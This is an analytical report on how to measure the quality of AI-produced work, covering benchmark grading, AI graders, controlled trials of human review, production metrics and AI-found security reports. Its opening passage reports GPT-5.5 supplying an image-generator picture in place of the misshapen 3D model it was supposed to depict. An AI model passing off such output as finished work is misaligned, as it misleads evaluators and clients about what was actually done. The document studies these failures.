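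Graders will miss some errors unless they open the right file. For one architecture project on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. Evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each deliverable, for projects that took freelancers 29 hours. Eleven minutes is enough to notice that a video stops after 8 seconds, but probably not to check every measurement in a floor plan.

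More careful grading is expensive. At $86 a review, making nine comparisons on each of GDPval's 220 tasks would cost about $170,000 per model, although graders probably get faster once they know a task. By the rule of three, showing that serious errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 deliverables would take about 3,000 reviews that found none, at a cost of $258,000. Even then, the result would be valid only if the experts caught every serious error. Because of the cost, expert studies rarely repeat each task often enough to measure reliability well.

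### Rubrics and AI graders

A rubric is a list of things a good answer must contain or do. Experts write it once, and an AI model can then check any number of answers against it. *APEX–Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. In one task, an agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. Its working folder also holds files about an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside the EU.

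Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes how professionals built each set of files around a project, then wrote tasks for it. The 480 tasks take experts about two hours each. Unlike in GDPval, no expert sees the finished work, so the professionals' judgement affects the scores only through the tasks and rubrics. Brand and Burnham consider grading without experts reasonable here because the rubrics list separate facts that are fairly easy to verify. They put the best score in February 2026 at 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6. They also note that the developers used AI to make the tasks harder, which may make them less typical of ordinary work.

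Rubrics work less well when quality is hard to break into parts. Mazeika and colleagues tried them for freelance projects and gave them up, because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Partial credit can also give too little weight to a serious error. A memo on a supplier contract that gets the notice date wrong still scores 90% if it meets the other nine criteria.

Epoch's tests of AI models on its own work show that work can meet much of a rubric and still be far from acceptable. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) followed this up in November with *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which none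 of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. One of the six was GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI advertises as producing "professional outputs that match industry standards" (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Epoch is a single employer with a small set of tasks, and other employers may be less demanding.

### What an agreement rate means

An AI model can also replace the expert in a direct comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues built a grader from GPT-5 that agreed with experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But a grader could match that rate without examining the work. The four OpenAI models whose win rates the paper lists won between 12.5% and 39% of their comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human's work would have agreed with the experts about 71% of the time on those models, if ties are ignored.

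The same problem affects the Remote Labor Index, whose evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.9% of deliverables at random would agree just as often, because they would both reject nearly everything. The agreement rate alone therefore can't rule out random choice, but the acceptance rates can. If three evaluators had chosen at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted only about 0.2% of deliverables, and the actual rates ranged from 0.8% to 2.5%.

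Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 for graders who agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 for graders who always agree. If each side won half the comparisons and there were no ties, chance agreement would be 50%. The experts' 71% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.42 and the AI grader's 66% a kappa of 0.32, which makes the gap between them look larger. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't use kappa because they considered it less suitable for their scores, in which a tie lies between a win and a loss.

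Agreement can also fall when the models improve. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center adjusted the judge to match human evaluators on four older models, then tried it on two new models.

| Models | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
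| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But human evaluators had rejected about two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 deliverables it accepted, even assuming it accepted everything they did. The Center attributes this to AI agents still being bad at operating professional software, which is necessary to judge this work properly. If so, the judge would miss a fake like GPT-5.5's bathroom for much the same reason that GPT-5.5 couldn't build the real one. A grader may also favour its own family of models. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5 grader agreed less with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models.

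With agreement at these levels, a developer can reasonably use an AI grader to check whether a new version is clearly better than the last, or to throw out obviously bad work before an expert looks at it. A buyer shouldn't read the grader's pass rate as the share of work a client would accept, or use it to choose between two systems that are a few points apart. Overall agreement also doesn't show whether the grader catches rare, serious errors. If 5% of deliverables contain such an error, a grader that missed them all could still agree with a perfect expert 95% of the time.

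Experts can correct some of the AI judge's errors by regrading a sample. Suppose the judge accepts 180 of 1,000 deliverables. Experts regrade a random sample from each group and accept 35% of those the judge accepted and 1% of those it rejected. The true acceptance rate is then about 7%, not 18%. Experts have to repeat the correction for each new model, because the judge's error differed across the models in the table. The correction also can't catch mistakes the experts miss, such as a wrong market size.

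## Controlled trials of people checking AI work

GDPval's cost formula assumes that an expert reviewer recognises every bad piece of work. In a simulation reported by Medical Economics (2025), doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients, and all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. A buyer who plans to rely on human review needs to know how long a check takes and how many errors it misses.

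Measures of time and accuracy can each mislead without the other. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a financial brief, which would take 90 minutes to write without AI. One compares it with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors in place. The second analyst looks far more productive if only time is measured. Lijo wants trials to audit the finished work as well as time it, but few do both.

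### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that timed 16 programmers working on their own open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

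Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had done so by 20%.

Checking the AI's work explains only part of the slowdown. In screen recordings, the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Without that 9%, the tasks would still have taken about 8% longer than tasks done without AI.

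Becker and colleagues didn't count the errors that got through, but Lijo found one indirect sign of them in the published data. Programmers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing their code after other contributors reviewed it on tasks with AI, and 9.7 minutes on tasks without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 19% is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%, and a method Lijo considers better suited to so few people gives a range from just below zero to 42%. Developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so the data are consistent with AI having sped up between 3% and 82% of the tasks. Becker and colleagues also warn that the developers were experts on large, mature projects, and that AI might help much more with unfamiliar code.

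METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR regards these results as unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them by hand, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. A separate analysis by METR (2026) of 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on AI-assisted tasks. But an AI model estimated how long each task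 would have taken by hand, and METR treats the figures as a soft upper limit.

Better AI can't remove the time spent on review. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a typical GDPval task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Lijo points out that if an expert reviews every attempt, even a perfect and instant AI would make the work only about 3.7 times faster.

### Invented sources in legal work

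Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two AI tools with 127 law students. The tools were OpenAI's o1-preview and vLex's Vincent AI, a legal product that bases its answers on documents it retrieves from a legal database. Each student did two assignments with each tool and two without AI (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). The six assignments included a client email, a contract and an analysis of a complaint.

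The researchers counted hallucinations in the finished work, such as a citation to a case that doesn't exist. The time savings below come from LawSites (2025), and the hallucination counts come from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), which quotes the study.

| Condition | Time saved on five of the six assignments | Hallucinations in the finished work |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 4 |
| Vincent AI | 14–37% | 3 |
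| o1-preview | 12–28% | 11 |

vLex advertises that its tool hallucinated less than the students did on their own, but a difference of 3 against 4 means nothing. Even the gap between 11 and 4 is weak evidence. If hallucinations occurred independently and equally often in both conditions, a split at least that uneven would happen about 12% of the time.

The counts also leave out hallucinations that students found and removed, so a buyer can't tell from them how well human review worked. For example, o1-preview may have produced 100 fake cases, of which the students caught 89, or only 11, of which they caught none.

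In a later trial at the University of Minnesota, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 law students wrote a memo and then revised it with AI. Weak drafts often improved, while some strong ones got worse. The students may have accepted changes they should have refused. But no comparison group revised without AI, and drafts that score unusually well the first time tend to score lower on a second marking anyway.

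### Consultants and a task chosen to fool the model

Dell'Acqua and colleagues, whose results Lijo re-analyses, gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary work but that GPT-4 handled badly.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

Compared with the group without AI, the last group saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 tasks. That is 47 minutes saved for each extra wrong answer, so the AI was worth using only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes.

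Consultants with GPT-4 were 25% faster and did better work on tasks that suited it. A consultant who could tell which tasks those were would have gained from using it, like the buyer who knew where the fixed agent failed.

### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated patient messaging with 20 primary care doctors. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each doctor saw 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors. epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal properly with the errors, and that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The study had no group of doctors writing replies from scratch, so it doesn't show whether the drafts led to more errors than unaided work would have.

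Reviewers have done much better with speech-recognition notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words may be easier to notice than wrong advice in a fluent reply, because they often turn a sentence into nonsense. In a different simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note.

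### Over-reliance and needless rejection

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and needless rejection is refusing output that is right. Researchers have to measure both, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but also refuses all the correct output.

Suppose two lawyers each check 100 contract reviews done by an AI, ten of which are wrong. Each lawyer accepts two of the ten wrong reviews, so both have an over-reliance rate of 20%. The first also rejects five of the 90 correct reviews, and the second rejects 45. If redoing a review costs $50, the first lawyer wastes $250 redoing correct reviews and the second wastes $2,250.

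A better test records each person's own answer before showing the AI's. If they then switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the AI clearly caused the error. Without that record, someone who agrees with a wrong AI answer might have given it anyway. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline.

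In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms shown with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
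| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion, so the effect of the wrong suggestions could be smaller than the gap between the columns.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and took 519 seconds per case, compared with 74% and 565 seconds for those without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected its good suggestions and others may never have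 asked it the right question, but the scores don't distinguish the two. Lijo summarises a later trial in which AI raised doctors' scores by 6.5% but added about two minutes per case.

### Are reviewers less alert when errors are rare?

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors when 10% of items are wrong, but only 50% when 1% are wrong. A tenfold drop in the AI's error rate then produces only a fourfold drop in the share of items that still contain an error after review, from 2% to 0.5%.

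These catch rates are illustrative, as are the others in this table.

| Reviewers' response to the better system | Caught when 10% are wrong | Caught when 1% are wrong | Share of items with an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay equally alert | 80% | 80% | 2% → 0.2% |
| Become less alert | 80% | 50% | 2% → 0.5% |
| Stop checking | 80% | 0% | 2% → 1% |
| Start out excellent, then slacken | 95% | 30% | 0.5% → 0.7% |

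The better system leads to more undetected errors only in the last row. This can happen only if its raw error rate is higher than the rate at which errors used to get past the reviewers, so it is a real danger where checking was already very good.

Checking less can also be sensible. If each check costs $30, reviewing 1,000 items costs $30,000. In the second row, that comes to $375 per error caught with the old system and $6,000 with the new one.

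Lijo works out how long a reviewer should spend. Let κ be the average time needed to find an error that is there, R the time to repair it and c the time it costs if it gets through. If an item is wrong with probability q, the best checking time is

κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R),

and when q is below q†, the reviewer shouldn't check at all. With κ = 5 minutes, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is 0.85%. When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the best checking time falls from about 12 minutes to less than one, and 0.85% of items still go out with an error. The buyer saves 11 minutes per item and gets work that is no cleaner. This result depends on how quickly longer checks find more errors, and Lijo shows that it changes under other assumptions.

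None of the trials described here gave professionals the same work at two different AI error rates, so the size of the error rate's effect on checking is unknown, but there are reasons to expect one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Mistakes may also become harder to see as systems improve. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately introduced errors into some of the ratings. The experts caught 55% of the ratings that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off.

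Motivating reviewers to check carefully can also be expensive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes Bastani and Cachon's (2025) result that, when an employer sees only whether the final work is right, the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile grows as errors become rarer. Suppose a careful check catches 80% of errors and takes effort that the reviewer values at $5. The bonus for each correct item has to be at least $62.50 when 10% of items are wrong and $625 when 1% are, and the employer would pay it on almost every item. Planting known errors and paying reviewers for the ones they find would be cheaper.

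Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to check AI work. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people learn mainly from the AI's failures, so they learn less from a more reliable system. The model implies that radiologists would have to read more than 90% of cases without decisive help from AI to keep their unaided skill.

Two surveys are consistent with the idea that people check AI answers more after meeting errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had met invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had met none. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had trouble with unreliable answers, 91.5% checked answers, compared with 80.8% of the others.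 But people who check more also find more errors, so the checking could have come first.

The main evidence against over-reliance comes from a real-world randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and it did little better than chance. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the test wouldn't reveal a doctor who accepted a wrong suggestion once in a hundred patients, the kind of lapse that matters when errors are rare.

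### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo did vary the stated error rate in an experiment, although the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked briefs containing figures from three companies' accounts and could look up the original figures one line at a time. Nine lookups covered everything. In its instructions, a lookup counted as three minutes lost and an undetected error as ten hours lost.

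In one part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no errors got through in 40 briefs. When they gave the rate as 3%, the model made no lookups on 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. Errors got through only when the model did not look at the relevant line.

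People may not respond so mechanically. But many companies now use AI to review AI work, and an exaggerated claim about a system's accuracy could lead the AI reviewer to miss errors. A confidence rating for each item would help a reviewer more than an overall accuracy rate, but the ratings from the most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker barely distinguished its successes from its failures.

### Aids to checking

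In *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues asked 206 law students to find passages in legal complaints and judge the complaints' quality. AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss in the quality of the students' work. A one-sentence AI summary made no difference, and students who got both saved less time than those who got only highlighting. The students were reading complaints rather than checking AI work.

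An earlier study by Norkute and colleagues (2021), which Nielsen and colleagues describe, is closer to a review task but had only two participants. The participants checked AI summaries of complaints in 83 seconds instead of 148 when shading showed which words had most influenced the summary. Highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time. The shading also made them trust the summaries more, and the times don't show whether they caught as many errors as they did without it.

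Links to sources should help for a similar reason, since people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify. Vincent AI's low hallucination count is consistent with this, but Vincent also differed from o1-preview in other ways.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of how an AI reached its answer don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. A wrong answer can come with a persuasive argument, which the reader still has to check.

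Automated tests cost almost nothing to run and run the same checks every time, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. This is partly why maintainers rejected so many of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

**A second AI reviewer.** For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI judges of clinical notes, and five kinds of remedy failed to fix it. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as other errors, finding a quarter to a third of each. A person may therefore add most by looking for what is missing.

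Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also take time to check. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 AI research papers, and 263 were real. If the papers had contained a tenth as many mistakes and the checker had raised as many false alarms, two-thirds of its flags would have been false. The checker also found only 60% of the mistakes the researchers planted.

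A second reviewer can waste money when the first draft is good enough. In another of Lijo's tests, having Claude Haiku 5.5 write the briefs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 check them cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write them alone. No errors got through with either method.

### Paid participants and professional practice

These studies could overstate over-reliance because mistakes in them don't have the consequences they would have in practice. A faulty reply in Biro and colleagues' simulation reached no patient, and a law student who cites an invented case in a controlled trial doesn't face a judge. Professionals who could lose a licence or a client may check more carefully.

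Other features of the trials could make them understate it. Errors were common, at 22% of the drafts in the message study and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions. Someone who spends eight hours a day reviewing work that is 99% right has far less reason to stay alert. The participants also knew researchers were watching.

A lawyer who uses the same tool for a year might learn that it misreads scanned contracts and start checking those first, or might stop checking after 500 good reviews in a row. Most of these experiments were too short to show either effect. Researchers could test for both by planting errors in professionals' ordinary work for several months, correcting missed errors before they caused harm, and tracking whether reviewers caught more or fewer over time.

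## Records from AI systems in use

A company that has used an AI system for a year has records of thousands of jobs that had real consequences, which a short trial can't provide. But the company usually doesn't have the right answer for each job, so it has to judge quality from signs such as a customer writing in again or a manager undoing a change.

### Signs of good and bad work

| Record | What it counts | How it can mislead |
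|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Outputs that someone approves or uses | Busy people approve work without reading it |
| Reversal | Outputs that someone later undoes | Nobody undoes a mistake that nobody has noticed |
| Rework | Editing needed before use | Few edits can mean good work or a careless editor |
| Escalation | Cases passed to a person | The rate also falls if customers can't find a way to reach a person |
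| Repeat contact | Customers who return with the same problem | Customers who give up don't return |
| Sampled audit | Errors an expert finds in a random sample | Small samples miss rare errors, and so do experts |
| Cost per accepted result | All spending divided by accepted outputs | Dropping a check makes the figure look better |

Suppose an AI agent receives 1,000 refund requests in a week, passes 200 to staff and closes the other 800. The company reports that the agent resolved 80%. But 120 of those 800 customers write in again about the same problem and another 80 give up, so the agent resolved only 60%. Subtracting the repeat contacts lowers the reported figure only to 68%, because customers who gave up look the same in the records as satisfied ones. The company could phone a random sample of customers who didn't write again, although those who gave up may be less willing to talk.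 This overcount matters more if the company pays its vendor for each resolved case.

For programming, *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) argues that agents have made code so cheap to produce that the number of changes or completed agent tasks is a poor guide to its value. It proposes counting accepted changes instead. A company can then calculate

cost per accepted result = (generation + checking + repairs) / accepted outputs.

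Suppose an AI system reviews the manufacturer's 200 contracts for $3 each and a lawyer checks each review for $30. The lawyer accepts 150, repairs 30 for $20 each and rejects 20. The total is $7,200 for 180 usable reviews, or $40 each. If the manufacturer stops checking and accepts everything, the cost falls to $3 per accepted review, but 50 of those reviews are faulty. The cost per accepted review is therefore comparable between periods or vendors only if the check stays the same.

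### How teams test their agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked developers how they test agents already in use. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and ran a survey that covered 86 systems in production or pilot use.

Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. In the survey, 74% of respondents used human review and 52% used an AI model as a judge. Only 31 people answered that question, so even if they were a random sample, the true share using human review could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. The sample wasn't random, since many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks.

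All the interviewed teams that used an AI judge also used human reviewers. The judge rated its confidence in each response, and experts read the responses with low ratings. Some teams also had experts read a random sample of the high-rated responses. Without this sample, experts would never see a mistake in a response that the judge had rated highly.

Some teams wait a long time to learn about mistakes. The developers of one agent that helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment find out about errors only from financial losses or delays for patients.

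Most of these agents also worked under tight restrictions. In the survey, 68% took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and some of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change it. A good record under these conditions partly reflects the restrictions, so it is weak evidence of how the same agent would perform alone. The figures date from 2025, and agents now work unaided for much longer. Pan and colleagues are following up with direct audits of deployed systems, which would rely less on what developers say about their own products.

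### Twice as many code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into the company's software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers compared each one's output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

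Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. He and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to AI, and their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

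The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, but this isn't reassuring because people also examined the code less closely. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

Total volume also grew 3.1-fold, so for every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. People commented on more pull requests than before (about 65, up from 39), but that number grew more slowly than the total.

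A steady reversal rate can hide a large increase in faults if people notice fewer of them. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Faulty changes | 50 (5%) | 300 (10%) |
| Share of faults that someone notices | 60% | 30% |
| Reversals | 30 (3%) | 90 (3%) |
| Faults left in the software | 20 | 210 |

He and colleagues had no count of defects, so they can't rule this out. They did check whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon afterwards. In the two weeks after such a change, the developer who made it was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. This check misses problems that appear later and repairs by other developers. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, so a gradual decline is still possible.

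The company's spending on its main AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or from under $2 to about $19 per pull request. At $100 an hour, 12 minutes of a reviewer's time would cost about the same, so a buyer who tracked only the AI bill could miss a large part of the cost.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Merged code may still not reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, using records of when they used AI. They matched users with similar developers and compared how their output changed after adoption. Coding activity, measured by saved changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete a programmer's lines. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to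 180%.

According to MIT Sloan's summary, the same developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. If activity is 2.8 times as high and releases 1.3 times as high, each release takes more than twice as many saved changes as before. Some of those releases may be larger or better, which a count doesn't measure. But in four app marketplaces, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total use.

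They attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At such a low value, more of one is of little use without more of the other. In a standard production formula with this elasticity and equal weight on both inputs,

output = [½ × AI^(−3) + ½ × human^(−3)]^(−1/3),

raising AI effort 2.8-fold while human effort stays at 1 increases output by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the example shows how a company could keep buying more AI and get little in return if it lacks people to decide what to build, check it and release it.

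Demirer, Musolff and Yang's figures are averages over many kinds of project, and a company's own average can hide large differences between tasks. For example, its coding agents might complete 80% of bug fixes without help but only 25% of new features.

The overall success rate depends on which tasks people hand over. If 40% of them are bug fixes, the agents complete 47% of all tasks. Raising that share to 60% would lift the success rate to 58% without any improvement in the agents. Programmers who learn what agents are good at will probably shift tasks in this way, so a rising success rate can overstate how much the agents have improved. A company can avoid this problem by reporting the success rate for each kind of task.

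### The backlog of flaws that AI has found

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a programme that uses its Claude models to find security flaws in widely used software. Much of this software is open source, and its maintainers, often volunteers, have to assess each report and write the fix. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which were as follows on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
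|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with the status of individual findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 entries marked "fixed". Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked "fixed".

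KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains why VulnCheck counts 217 patched flaws while another count gives 629. The larger figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. By that count, 12% of reported flaws have a patch, compared with 4% by VulnCheck's. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products in the same post. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs, but by either count most reports haven't led to a fix.

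Some of the backlog exists because patches take time. According to a message by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of patches for 97 of them (6%). By November the patched share had doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Anthropic gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, the share of reviewed findings that the security firms confirmed. The rate covers only 17% of all findings, and the firms gave priority to those that seemed most serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate also counts duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without the firms' check, so the rate doesn't apply to them.

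### What the maintainers received

One group of maintainers has published its verdict on a whole batch of reports. The team behind curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, signed up for Anthropic's free scanning service in October 2026. On 5 November it received an email about 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's assessment:

| Verdict | Reports |
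|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about.

Whether this is a good result depends on what counts as success. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified something to fix, which is close to Anthropic's 94.2%. But only 11% described an actual vulnerability, although all were presented as vulnerability reports. This is partly because curl had recently raised its standard for calling a minor problem a vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks findings were presented as security problems much too readily. The reports were also too long, and although many included patches, people usually still had to work out the fix themselves.

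Before AI reports began arriving in large numbers, curl received three or four security reports a week, and assessing each one took several people hours to days (Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025). In October 2026, its security team received about ten reports a day for several days in a row, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 24 October. If each report took one person four hours, ten a day would keep five maintainers busy full time, and the team had seven members in 2025.

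Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that maintainers should not follow advice to ignore AI reports, because the reports are typically correct and ignoring real flaws would leave users exposed. Accurate reports are therefore more of a burden than obvious nonsense, which a maintainer can quickly dismiss. The curl team decided to handle reports of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders could help assess them (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026).

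The sender could do more of the checking. Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws by 8 October but had reviewed only about 6,000, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that opt in now get reports sooner and do more of the checking themselves. KIberblick, a much smaller service, checks every finding and shows how to reproduce it before sending a report. It says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The contrast with Anthropic's 12% only suggests that checking helps, because the 80% is KIberblick's own figure and its projects may be easier to fix. A sender who measures success by the number of findings has little reason to check them, because someone else has to deal with the weak reports.

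### Auditing 100 outputs a week

Random audits can estimate the errors that acceptance and reversal records miss. Suppose the manufacturer's AI system produces 2,000 contract summaries and supplier notices a week. An expert audits 100 chosen at random and finds two serious errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, or 40 serious errors in the week. The 95% interval by Wilson's formula is 0.55% to 7.0%, or 11 to 140 errors. If the expert had found none, the rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three.

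The estimate also assumes that the expert catches every serious error in the sample. If the expert catches only 80%, the estimate rises to 2.5%, or 50 errors. Planting a few known errors would show what share the expert actually catches.

To know when to audit more, the manufacturer needs to decide beforehand what rate of serious errors it can tolerate. Suppose that limit is 1% of outputs.

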